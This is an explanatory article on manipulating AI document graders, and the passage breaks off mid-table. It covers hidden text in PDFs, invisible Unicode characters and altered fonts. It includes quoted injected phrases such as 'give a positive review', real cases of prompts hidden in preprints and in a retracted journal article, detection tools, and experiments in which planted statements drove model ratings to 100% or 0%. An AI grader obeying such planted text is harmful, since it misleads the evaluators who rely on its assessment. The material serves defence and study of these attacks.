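# Security risks of AI document review in contracts, academic evaluation and other high-stakes grading

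## How AI systems assess documents, and who can interfere

In AI document review, a language model reads a document and returns a score, a summary or an answer that someone then acts on. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Academic conferences use AI review for research papers, schools for student essays, and companies for contracts and job applications. The practice carries a particular security risk because whoever writes the document usually gains from a good result and also chooses the words that the model will process.

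The submitter is the person or organisation whose document is being assessed, such as an author, a student, an applicant or the other party to a contract. The evaluator is whoever uses the AI system to assess it. A model that assigns a score or verdict is called an AI grader, or an AI reviewer if the document is a research paper.

### Five steps from file to decision

These systems differ in detail but share five steps. The system receives a file, and software converts it to text. The software then combines that text with a question or a rubric, which is a set of written scoring criteria. A language model produces an answer or a score. Finally, a person acts on the output, or a fixed rule such as a cut-off mark determines the outcome.

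The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a large AI conference, gave an official AI review to all 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 edition. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A tool called olmOCR converted each submitted PDF into text with simple formatting marks, and the model received both versions. The model then assessed the paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage had its own instructions and also received the prompts and results of all earlier stages, so a misreading at the first stage, or a planted sentence that worked there, remained in the model's input at the fifth. After a round of self-criticism, the system issued a written review without a score or recommendation. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under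 a dollar per paper. Senior committee members read the AI review alongside at least two human reviews and made the decision themselves.

A student essay goes through fewer steps. The student uploads a file or types into a form, so the software may have little to convert unless the essay is handwritten. The software adds the essay question and the mark scheme, and the model returns a mark with comments. A teacher then confirms the mark, or it goes straight into the gradebook.

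The third step is different for a supplier's contract. The buyer's software combines the draft with a list of questions about whether the supplier caps its liability, whether the agreement renews automatically, and who owns the data. The model returns a summary and perhaps a list of risky clauses. A lawyer or purchasing manager then reads this output, but may not read the forty-page draft itself.

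Converting a document into text for the model can introduce errors even when nobody is cheating. Respondents to the AAAI survey complained that the AI reviews misread some equations and tables, and the organisers had to convert a few papers by hand because of unusual graphics. Bradley Emi of Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (2025) that an ordinary PDF reader often mishandled line numbers, images and tables in submissions to another conference. The text that reaches the model can therefore differ from the page a person sees, and a submitter can add to those differences on purpose.

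### Orders and material in one stream

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write, and it can contain much more than the document under review. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), Zhu, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, review 1,441 conference papers. Each prompt contained the paper, an instruction to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths, a fixed form with fields for strengths, weaknesses and a rating, and a reference paper for every permitted score. Human reviewers had agreed unanimously on each reference paper's score, and the model was to award a score only if the new paper matched or exceeded the reference paper at that level.

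A person sees three kinds of text here: orders, yardsticks and the thing to be measured. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the whole sequence so far it computes a probability for each possible next token, adds one to the sequence, and repeats. The rating comes out in the same way as any other word. Where the form calls for a number, the model is in effect computing

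P(score | instructions, rubric, document)

and every sentence of the document can shift that probability. A well-designed experiment ought to shift it. A sentence addressed to the model can shift it too, and nothing in the arithmetic separates the legitimate influence from the other.

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for a surname, and the database runs it. The remedy is to send the command and the surname separately, so that the database can never interpret the surname as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the Centre in December 2025, that language models allow no equivalent fix, because inside the model there is only ever a "next token". Developers can train a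 model to prioritise the evaluator's instructions, and they can put markers around the document. He regards both as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

The missing boundary makes manipulation possible, but not every planted instruction works. When Zhu and colleagues hid broad instructions in papers, the ratings rose only modestly, while instructions aimed at particular fields of the review form had a much larger effect. The size of the effect depends on the model, the prompt and the wording, and only experiments can determine it.

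Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that override the developer's. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker does not use the system but leaves instructions in material that the model will later process for someone else. In one demonstration, text that the user could not see on a web page changed the behaviour of the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. The paper compared processing such material to running a stranger's program on one's own computer.

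A submitter can normally use only indirect prompt injection, because the evaluator writes the prompt and the submitter supplies only the document. In David C's example, a recruitment system uses a model to check whether a CV meets the requirements, and the CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

### Why assessment is a hard case

An AI grader cannot simply ignore untrusted text, because that text is what it has to judge. Most advice on indirect prompt injection is meant for tasks where the untrusted text is incidental, such as planning a trip, where an assistant can skip a suspicious web page and use another. If a grader removes a passage that looks manipulative, it may also remove part of the answer, and a paper about prompt injection will legitimately contain examples of it.

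Restricting a model's privileges while it reads untrusted text can keep a grader away from other files and tools, but it can't protect the score. David C takes a rule of thumb from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. This works well for an email assistant. A stranger has no right to send messages from the user's account, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't have that right either. The rule can't be fully applied to essay grading, because the student has no right to set the mark and the model has to set it.

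Delivering the attack is also easier in document review. The attackers Greshake and colleagues considered mostly plant text on a website and hope that someone's assistant retrieves it, whereas a submitter gives the file directly to the evaluator and can test the attack beforehand. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on manipulated peer reviews, describes how an attacker can refine the wording against a stand-in model, without access to the real model's inner workings or training data.

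The weakness extends beyond academic papers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys security research on models that evaluate other material, and lists attacks on the judging model as one of its five main categories.

### Who can interfere, and to what end

Submitters have the easiest access and the most obvious motive, though they are not always seeking a better score. *Publish to Perish* (2025) distinguishes authors who want a favourable review from those who want to detect whether a reviewer is using AI. It also considers authors who submit to a venue that forbids AI reviewing but suspect that some "honest-but-lazy" reviewers do it anyway.

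People can also manipulate AI review without giving the model instructions. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) lists four threats to AI-assisted review: prompt injection, small edits chosen to alter the evaluation, tampering with a model's training data, and shaping a text to suit known tendencies of AI reviewers. The last is hard to forbid because it overlaps with ordinary good writing.

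*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on peer review by stage and marks each as evidenced or merely feasible. Some of the "evidenced" marks rest on the paper's own experiments with two AI reviewers and real conference submissions, so the label does not always mean that someone has been caught cheating. The table below is arranged by the five steps and draws on this paper and the wider list of threats in Greshake and colleagues.

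| Who | Steps | What they can do | Aim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | 1–3 | Put instructions or tailored wording into the file | Raise a score | Experiments, and real hidden prompts in 2025 preprints |
| Submitter | 1–3 | Tell the model to pass over a flaw or a clause | Suppress a finding | Greshake and colleagues observed selective and distorted summaries in search assistants |
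| Submitter | 1–3 | Tell the model to refuse or break off | Stop the assessment | A recognised threat to AI applications in general |
| Submitter | 3–4 | Direct a model with tools or stored files to pass material out | Take confidential data | Demonstrated on general assistants, not on graders |
| Rival | 3 | Plant text in a source that the system looks up, or in a document that shares the same prompt | Lower a competitor's score | Follows from how the systems work; no known case in peer review |
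| Rival with fake accounts | 5 | Coordinate false signals about a paper | Lower or raise a score | Wang and colleagues rate collusion as feasible in theory |
| Reviewer or other insider | 3, 5 | Write a slanted prompt, or choose which output to pass on | Raise or lower a score | Zhu and colleagues found ratings highly sensitive to the reviewer's prompt |
| Software supplier, or someone who corrupts its data | 2, 4 | Alter the conversion, or train the model to favour documents with a secret mark | Raise or lower scores across many documents | No confirmed attack on academic training data |

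Rivals need a way to get text into the prompt, and a system that handles each document alone gives them very few. At AAAI, the significance stage gave them one by searching the web for related literature. The designers told the model to restrict its references to work published at relevant venues, but this instruction in the prompt was a weaker safeguard than a filter in the search software would have been. A company that asks a model to rank several bids together makes interference easier, since the prompt then contains every bidder's text.

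How much confidential data an attacker can steal depends on what the grader can access. A model given only one essay and a mark scheme can leak little except the mark scheme. A contract tool with access to the buyer's earlier deals and negotiating limits can leak far more, especially if it can also send messages or open links.

Insiders do not need injection, because they write the AI's instructions. They can also change a file after someone submits it. Semafor reported that the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning put hidden text into papers before sending them to reviewers, to catch those who used AI against the rules.

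### How common the practice is

The newest figures on AI use come from peer review. Frontiers, an open-access publisher, surveyed 1,645 researchers and found that 53% of reviewers use AI tools (*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, 2025). IOP Publishing surveyed 348 people in the physical sciences in 2025 and put the figure at 32%, which it compared with 12% in a global survey by the publisher Wiley a year earlier. The samples and questions differ too much for the three numbers to show a trend, but both 2025 figures are well above the older one.

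A hidden instruction in a manuscript can reach only reviewers who give the manuscript to a chatbot, and these percentages don't measure how many do. The most common use among IOP's respondents was improving grammar and flow, and a reviewer who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a finished report never exposes the model to the manuscript. According to UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?*, 13% said they upload entire manuscripts for the chatbot to summarise or digest.

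Other estimates come from the reviews themselves. Emi ran Pangram's detector over the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), written in 2025. It classed 21% of them, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram sells the detector and reported the error rates itself, but it also ran a sensible check on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was in general use, and the detector classed none of them as fully AI-generated. In earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues estimated that between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at several AI conferences was AI-modified.

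The ICLR papers received about four reviews each. If the AI-generated reviews had been distributed at random, roughly six papers in ten would have had at least one (1 − 0.79⁴ ≈ 0.61), so an author who planted an instruction would have had a reasonable chance of an AI system reading it.

Much of this use breaks the rules. ICLR lets reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar but treats a review written entirely by AI as a possible breach of its code of ethics. Elsevier, a large journal publisher, lets reviewers use AI to polish reports they have written but tells them not to share manuscripts with AI tools (Panda, 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*). A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot anyway has set up all five steps alone, and the journal cannot screen what goes in.

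At AAAI, where the use of AI reviews was official, only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a voluntary survey said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said that it had not. The system gave no scores, so AI reviews could well have more influence in a process where the model does assign them.

None of these percentages carries over to exam marking, contract review or the courts, where different people use different software under different rules.

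## How a file can show a person one text and a model another

A PDF consists largely of instructions that place characters at specific positions on the page, in a given font, size and colour. A viewer program follows these instructions to draw the page. The file can also hold pictures, comments and metadata such as the document's title and author. It doesn't have to contain a clean copy of the text in reading order, so software that feeds a PDF to a language model often has to reconstruct the words.

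A text extractor collects the machine-readable characters stored in a file, called its text layer. The file stores a code for each character. The font turns that code into the shape a person sees, and a separate table turns it into the letter the extractor returns. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that the PDF standard deliberately separates these two mappings so that people can search and copy text set in unusual fonts, and that it does not require them to agree. If the table is missing, extractors work out the letter from the shape's internal name or from the code itself, and different programs reach different answers.

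White text on a white page has character codes, positions and a font, just like visible text. An extractor that doesn't check how the page looks returns the white text with the rest, and the model receives it as ordinary text. An instruction hidden this way is a hidden prompt. The same method works just as well for hiding a false claim that contains no instruction.

### Ways to conceal text

The simplest methods are to set a sentence in the background colour or in letters too small to notice. A submitter can also make the text transparent, place it beyond the edge of the page, cover it with a picture or put it in a layer that is switched off by default. Filters that search for particular tricks tend to miss the others. When Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor with built-in protection against hidden prompts, it removed tiny text and switched-off layers but still extracted white,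 transparent and covered text.

A person may see text in a figure that a text extractor misses. A chart exported from drawing software may contain ordinary characters, which the extractor will return, but a screenshot contains only pixels, so the extractor returns nothing. A model that receives the page as an image can read small print that a person would have to zoom in to see.

Metadata and comments normally do not appear on the visible page. They affect the assessment only if the conversion software passes them to the model, and not all programs do. Web pages have the same problem. Thienpreecha and Subramanian note in *CrackedPDFs* (2026) that browsers do not display comments in a page's code, but the comments remain in the raw text that some systems give to a model.

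Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use, includes several characters that are invisible in any colour or size. They survive in Word files and web forms as well as PDFs. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes an obsolete Unicode block that duplicates the ordinary alphabet in characters that almost no font displays. Security researchers have reported since 2024 that several leading models follow instructions written in these characters.

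The danger to an ordinary AI grader is probably smaller than those reports suggest. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, gave five models 30 trivia questions, each with a different answer encoded in invisible characters. When the models couldn't run code and had no hints about the encoding, they gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code but had no hints, they gave it between 0 and 11% of the time. The most susceptible models followed the hidden text almost every time, but only when they had both code and hints. Graves put the hints in the system prompt, which holds the evaluator's standing instructions, and a submitter normally can't write there. A grader that only reads and scores can't run code and has no such hints. The results cover two companies' models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and other models may decode such characters more readily.

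A submitter can use a manipulated font to store one sentence in a file and display another, because the font alone determines the shapes on the page. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes test papers in which the page showed harmless wording, such as a copyright notice, while the stored characters spelled out an instruction to the AI reviewer. A search for white or tiny letters would not detect this method, because it needs no invisible text. The method is older than AI grading. Liu and Ming cite a 2017 attack that used fonts to mask the content of PDFs from online services.

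The order of the words can also differ. A PDF doesn't have to store its text in reading order, so an extractor may return a two-column page one column at a time when a person is meant to read across. A price can then end up next to the wrong item, even though every word is visible on the page.

Liu and Ming built 25 such mismatches, 11 of which used hidden text, and ran them through 16 PDF programs and conversion services. Every program produced at least one mismatch. Adobe Acrobat returned text that contradicted its own display for 9 of the 25, and PDFium, an open-source PDF library, did so for 22. An earlier paper, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025), also tested Word and web files. It tried 19 concealment techniques on five common document loaders, programs that prepare files for language models, and 74.4% of the 357 attempts succeeded.

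### Which tools pass hidden text to the model

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), Janis Keuper of Offenburg University tested this step for peer review before measuring how hidden prompts affect review scores. He placed a sentence above the title of a paper in a conference template, using normal black type in one version, white type in another, and letters too small to notice in a third. He then inspected the output of the conversion tools. Chat services don't show their converted text, so he asked ChatGPT and Gemini a question that they could answer only if the sentence had reached them.

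All the tools extracted the black sentence. ChatGPT, the text extractor PyMuPDF and Mistral OCR also extracted the white and tiny versions when they received the PDF itself. Gemini's website extracted neither, and nor did Mistral OCR when Keuper gave it a picture of the page. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts a picture of text into characters. The Mistral result matters to buyers of such software because a product with OCR in its name may still use the text layer if the file contains one.

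Keuper tested web services as they were in 2025, and their operators can change the conversion software at any time without renaming the product. Liu and Ming ran a similar test on a larger scale in 2026, with seven commercial services. They planted harmless false statements in one-page documents and asked each service to summarize the document or answer a question. They counted a mismatch as successful if the hidden version appeared in at least one of ten replies. This criterion is generous, but in 161 of the 169 successful combinations of service, mismatch and task, the hidden version appeared in at least eight replies. When they removed the mismatches and changed nothing else, none of 1,260 replies contained the planted material.

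Every service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches when used through a developer interface. The conversion software mattered more than the model. Three Anthropic models of very different ability were vulnerable to the same 15, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 directly from OpenAI and 17 through Microsoft's cloud service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was vulnerable to 19 on Anthropic's chat website and 15 through its developer interface. An evaluator who tests a suspicious file on a chat website therefore learns little about the grading system the organisation runs.

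Gemini's website still appeared to read short documents as images. None of the 25 mismatches worked on files of 1, 40 or 80 pages. Liu and Ming then put the manipulated page at the end of a 120-page file, and 21 of the 25 worked. The website gave the user no sign of any change. Liu and Ming suspect that the cost of processing images leads the service to switch to text extraction for long files, which would include many doctoral theses and contracts with long schedules.

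The companies' documentation explains part of this pattern. Anthropic's *PDF support* says the system converts each page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same combination for models that can process images. The model therefore receives both the hidden sentence and an image of the page without it, and neither description mentions checking that the two match. Google's *Document understanding* says Gemini reads PDFs with "native vision", but 12 mismatches worked through Google's developer interface, so the model was evidently receiving text from the file there too.

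Word files, a common format for essays and draft contracts, get even less protection, because all three companies give the model only the text and no image of the page. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* says that the company's chat service also drops the images for PDFs of more than 100 pages.

### One page read in three ways

Suppose a supplier sends a buyer a page with two visible sentences and a third between them in white type. In the hidden sentence, the supplier promises to pay a penalty for late delivery, which makes the offer look better to the buyer's software than to the buyer.

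| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| Text extractor | Delivery takes 30 days. Late delivery carries a penalty of 10%. Payment is due on receipt. |
| Image reader | Delivery takes 30 days. Payment is due on receipt. |
| Comparison of the two | Stored in the file but missing from the page: "Late delivery carries a penalty of 10%." |

If the buyer uses software to check whether the supplier pays for delays, a model that receives only the extracted text will probably answer yes. A model that receives only the image should answer no, as a careful human reader would. But the buyer would discover that the supplier had concealed something only by comparing the extracted text with the text in the image.

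The comparison depends on accurate reading, though. If the image reader mistakes "30 days" for "80 days", the comparison will show a second difference, and someone will have to work out that it came from a misreading.

### Always reading the image

An evaluator could discard the text layer and convert every page into an image, because an image reader does not detect text that leaves no mark on the page. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against a manipulated text layer, provided that the system does it for every page of every document. It also protects against manipulated fonts and scrambled word order, because the software reads the same shapes that a person sees.

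But software can detect marks that people can't see. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne found in *PhantomLint* (2025) that Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, could read letters one shade away from pure white on a white background. Murray had to blur low-contrast areas of the page before Tesseract missed such letters, as a human reader would. The same problem can arise with very small type if the system renders the page at high resolution. Image reading also doesn't protect against an instruction in plain view, such as one in the small print of a figure that nobody examines closely.

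Accuracy is a separate problem. A mark scheme for mathematics is of little use if the software gets the student's formula wrong, as the AAAI reviews did with some equations. Klein (2025), in *Why PDF-Native Extraction Beats Vision Models for Document Intelligence*, reports that image-based systems struggle with complex layouts and crossed-out text. Klein was writing for Artifex, which makes PyMuPDF, so she had a commercial interest, and her article doesn't establish how often such errors occur. Misreading crossed-out text would still be serious in a contract, because a model could treat a deleted clause as still in force.

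### Comparing the page with its text layer

Murray's PhantomLint compares a document's stored text with the text visible on the page. It first divides a PDF or web page into blocks of text and searches them for passages that resemble any of ten phrases typical of hidden prompts. For each suspicious block, it makes a picture of the smallest area of the page that contains the block and runs OCR on it. It flags only suspicious words that are missing from the picture. Because it checks whether text is visible, not how it was hidden, it can in principle catch hiding methods that nobody has yet listed.

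Murray first tested PhantomLint on 26 specially made files that hid prompts in nine ways, and it detected the prompt in all of them. He then searched the web and found 113 real documents with hidden prompts, mostly CVs and research papers. Almost all the prompts in CVs were instructions to recommend the candidate. PhantomLint detected at least part of the hidden prompt in every document and did not flag six others in which the prompt was visible.

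The perfect detection rate calls for some caution because Murray found the real documents by searching for stock phrases like those PhantomLint looks for. PhantomLint's initial search could miss a prompt in unusual wording, which would then never reach the comparison. It could also miss the white sentence about late delivery in the example above, which contains no instruction. To catch false claims as well, an evaluator would have to compare the whole page and sort through more harmless differences.

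To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on all 3,257 available papers accepted by a large machine learning conference in 2025. It wrongly flagged three, two because of letters outside the English alphabet and one because of a long passage in very small type. The false positive rate, or share of harmless documents wrongly flagged, was about 0.09%. The organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none in this collection. Either the authors had removed them by then or it missed them.

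Checking took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a laptop from 2021. At that speed, one laptop would need about 18 days for all the papers AAAI reviewed, but an organiser could easily divide the work among many computers. Liu and Ming wrote a faster scanner that looks for suspicious structures in the file without converting pages to images. It took under 0.3 seconds per paper, while a full conversion to images and OCR took more than 20 seconds on the same machine.

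### When hidden text is harmless

A difference between the visible page and the text layer doesn't prove that anyone is cheating. Authors add written descriptions to figures for screen readers, the programs that read documents aloud to blind people. Scanning software often lays invisible text over the picture of a page to make it searchable. Graves warns against deleting every invisible character, because Indian scripts and emoji legitimately use one called the zero-width joiner.

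Liu and Ming ran their fast scanner on 4,722 published academic papers, and 6.8% contained fonts that it marked with high confidence as a possible source of mismatch. They examined a random 30 of these findings and found nothing malicious. Most came from TeX, the typesetting system in which many scientists write their papers, because it often embeds fonts without the table that connects codes to letters. A conference that rejected papers on this signal would mainly punish people for using standard software. Replacement text and hidden text each appeared in about 0.1% of the papers or fewer.

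The CrackedPDFs benchmark, published in July 2026, tests whether a detector can tell harmful hidden text from harmless changes to a file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, worksheets and policy notices, and produced 29,322 PDFs from them. A third of the files contained hidden instructions. The rest were clean files or "matched confounders", harmless variants of the same documents. Without the confounders, a detector could score well just by recognising traces of the software that modified the files.

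They kept all versions of a document on the same side of the split between training and test data, and tested each detector on 2,919 files. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of attacks found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | F1 on the test files |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a guard that classifies extracted text | 0.390 |
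| Logistic regression on file structure alone | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, a stronger statistical method, on file structure alone | 0.651 |
| Hybrid of file structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model on extracted text | 1.000, but relied on a shortcut |

A guard is a separate model or filter that screens a document for injected instructions. Meta's PromptGuard received only extracted text and found about a quarter of the attacks. The conversion had already discarded the evidence that the text was invisible. The perfect score at the bottom of the table overstates how well the word-frequency model detects attacks. The benchmark's software had wrapped every hidden instruction in the same marker, and the model had learned to recognise that marker and other artificial phrases. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed these clues from the text they gave the hybrid detector.

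The hybrid missed only 2 of 973 attacks but wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4.0%). In a separate comparison limited to the attacks and their matched confounders, it was 95.9% accurate, which amounts to about 80 errors. Almost all the wrongly flagged files must therefore have been confounders, about 8% of which it flagged. However, it gave the manipulated file a higher suspicion score than its harmless partner in all 973 pairs, so a stricter threshold might remove some of these errors.

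At AAAI's scale, a false positive rate of 4.0% would wrongly flag about 920 papers, compared with about 21 at PhantomLint's rate. The two rates were measured on very different documents, though, and neither detector has a published result on the other's test set. Real papers with TeX fonts could be harder for the hybrid than tidy synthetic invoices.

The detector also performed worse on some concealment methods that were not in its training data. With acrostics, which spell out a message in the initial letters of other text, it ranked the manipulated file above the harmless one in only 42% of pairs, worse than chance. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that the detector would withstand an attacker who adapts to it, and they did not test it on scanned documents.

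## Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025 the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers from 14 academic institutions contained hidden prompts meant to get praise from AI reviewers. All 17 were on arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, the institutions were in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea, China and the United States, and most of the papers were in computer science. The practice apparently began in November 2024, when Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested on social media that a hidden prompt could spare authors a harsh AI review.

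Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, ran a similar search on arXiv on 7 July 2025, using typical phrases such as "give a positive review". Lin found 18 papers with hidden prompts of four types (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2026).

| Type | Papers | What the prompt asks the AI reviewer to do |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Write a favourable review; in two papers, also leave out anything negative |
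| Acceptance | 3 | Recommend acceptance and praise the paper's contribution, rigour and novelty |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | Praise a given list of strengths and mention only trivial weaknesses |

The 18 papers contain only six different wordings, and the combined type joins two of the others. Lin thinks this repetition suggests that authors copied the prompts from one another. Superinteressante reports that one detailed outline, 186 words long, was squeezed into the space after a full stop.

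Lin's count is a minimum, because the search could find only familiar wording in publicly available papers. An author could put a prompt in the file sent to the journal and leave it out of the public version. An author could also disguise the wording to avoid a keyword search, and *Publish to Perish* found in tests that disguised prompts could still work. Lin also searched four other preprint servers and used Google Scholar to look for prompts in published papers, but found none. By November 2026, other academics had found one prompt on one of those servers and another in a journal article.

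### A preprint and a retracted article

According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026), Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who investigates problems in published research, found the SSRN preprint through a Google Scholar search for typical prompts. He then searched the PDF for the word "Ignore" and found a tiny text box inside a figure, with letters in exactly the same colour as the graph. The prompt asked for a "balanced but ultimately good review", which would probably make a reviewer less suspicious than unqualified praise.

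The journal article appeared in October 2026 in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. Its five authors work at Northeast Forestry University in China. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the phrases in the article included "avoid mentioning any negative aspects".

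Taylor & Francis announced on 19 November that it had retracted the article after an investigation. The authors confirmed that they had put a hidden prompt in the revised manuscript, and the corresponding author agreed to the retraction. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the prompt was in the data availability statement, where authors explain how others can obtain their data.

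These are two separate cases, although Retraction Watch covered them in the same report. Brown's prompt was in a figure in the preprint and does not appear in the journal version. The retracted article's prompt was in the data availability statement and remained there after publication. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) also treats the preprint as a separate case, and adds that the retracted article's prompt was in white one-point type.

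Brown's case is an example of the gap in Lin's count, because someone who read only the journal version could not have known about the prompt. In the Taylor & Francis case, the authors put the prompt in a revised manuscript. Revisions usually follow the first reviews, so they may have been aiming at a second round. The retraction notice doesn't establish whether any reviewer used AI or whether the prompt affected the journal's decision. Arsel also blames the publisher, because a final copyedit should have caught the text.

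### The defence that the prompts were traps

Researchers who hid prompts in their 2025 preprints disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. One decided the prompt was inappropriate and withdrew the paper. Another called the prompts a defence against "lazy reviewers" who shouldn't be using AI at all, according to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*. This argument has some force because the prompts affect only reviews that involve AI, and authors have few ways to prove that a reviewer broke the rules.

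Lin replies that the wording doesn't fit the supposed purpose of exposing reviewers who use AI. An author who only wanted to do that could ask the model for something useless, such as a review of a different paper. The prompts in the 18 preprints were consistently requests for something that would help the author.

A hidden prompt asking for a favourable review would also make a poor trap. A favourable review would not reliably show the author that the prompt had worked, because people and AI systems also write favourable reviews of papers that contain no prompt. An author who did recognise the result would then have to report a reviewer who had recommended acceptance. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes how conference organisers set their own traps in 2026, using prompts that made a model write telltale phrases.

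James Heathers, who investigates scientific misconduct at Linnaeus University, told the journal Nature that authors who hide such prompts are trying to exploit other people's dishonesty. Lin calls this a "questionable research practice", a category below outright misconduct, because that label doesn't require proof of intent and some authors may have copied a prompt without much thought. The organisers of ICLR 2026, however, classed hidden instructions to AI systems as research misconduct.

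### How far hidden prompts have moved scores

Researchers test hidden prompts by having a model review the same papers with and without them. In a December 2024 experiment that Lin cites, Rui Ye and colleagues raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99 out of 10 with hidden text that told the model to emphasise strengths and describe any weaknesses as "minor and easily fixable". The same phrase appears in the detailed outlines that Lin found in preprints, so it may come from the experiment.

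In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used Ye's method on 50 rejected papers, most of them ICLR 2025 submissions, and tested four automated review systems. The simplest system, LLM-Review, gives no scores, so OpenAI's GPT-4.1 estimated a score from each review by all four systems. LLM-Review's average rose from 6.88 to 9.30, and the averages of the other three rose by between 0.70 and 1.68.

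The researchers' own system showed the smallest average rise in score, but its results varied widely. It detected the hidden text in 8 of the 50 cases, about one in six, and in most of those it treated the text as a serious ethical violation. The standard deviation of the change in score was 2.46 points, far larger than the average change, which suggests that sharp falls for some papers offset large rises for others.

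Teo and colleagues attribute the detections partly to the system's design and partly to its model, Claude, receiving each PDF as both text and images. The hidden text was missing from the images. This is some evidence that a model with both versions can notice a mismatch, although Claude failed to in 42 of the 50 cases.

In a much larger experiment, Keuper tested which conversion tools extract hidden text, then had ten models review 1,000 randomly selected submissions to ICLR 2024. In the reviewing prompt, which contains the reviewer's own instructions, Keuper told the models that ICLR accepts fewer than 25% of papers and that an accepted paper must be outstanding. Keuper placed a short statement in front of each converted paper, in one version calling the paper really good and asking for high scores, and in the other calling it really bad and asking for low ones.

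The table shows the percentage of ratings of 6 ("borderline accept") or above for seven of the models. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

| Model | No added statement | Positive statement | Negative statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 |
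| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Llama and DeepSeek barely reacted to either statement, but they would not make good reviewers, because they gave ratings that were not on the form, such as 4, in 56% and 70% of reviews respectively. Keuper suspects that a model's ability to follow instructions precisely also makes it easy to manipulate. If so, choosing a less capable model gives an evaluator little protection, because the model may ignore the evaluator's instructions as well as the author's.

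### Why a lenient reviewer leaves little to gain

Gemini 2.5 Pro already accepted 94% of the papers, so Keuper's positive statement could raise its acceptance rate by only six percentage points. The negative statement reduced the rate to zero. Testing only the positive statement would have made the model look almost immune to hidden instructions.

*Publish to Perish* describes a small test of a hidden prompt that others had found in real preprints. The researchers added it to two papers that ICLR had rejected. They asked GPT-4o for strengths, weaknesses and a rating from 1 to 10, five times for each version of each paper. The ratings were already high without the prompt, averaging 8.3 and 8.0. With it, they averaged 8.7 and 8.0, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't call the prompt effective.

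A paper with an 8 can gain at most two points, however well a prompt works. A paper with a 5 can gain five. One way to compare experiments is to divide the actual rise by the largest possible rise:

share of available rise = (score after − score before) / (10 − score before)

| Experiment | Before | After | Actual rise | Largest possible rise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 5.34 | 7.99 | 2.65 | 4.66 | 57% |
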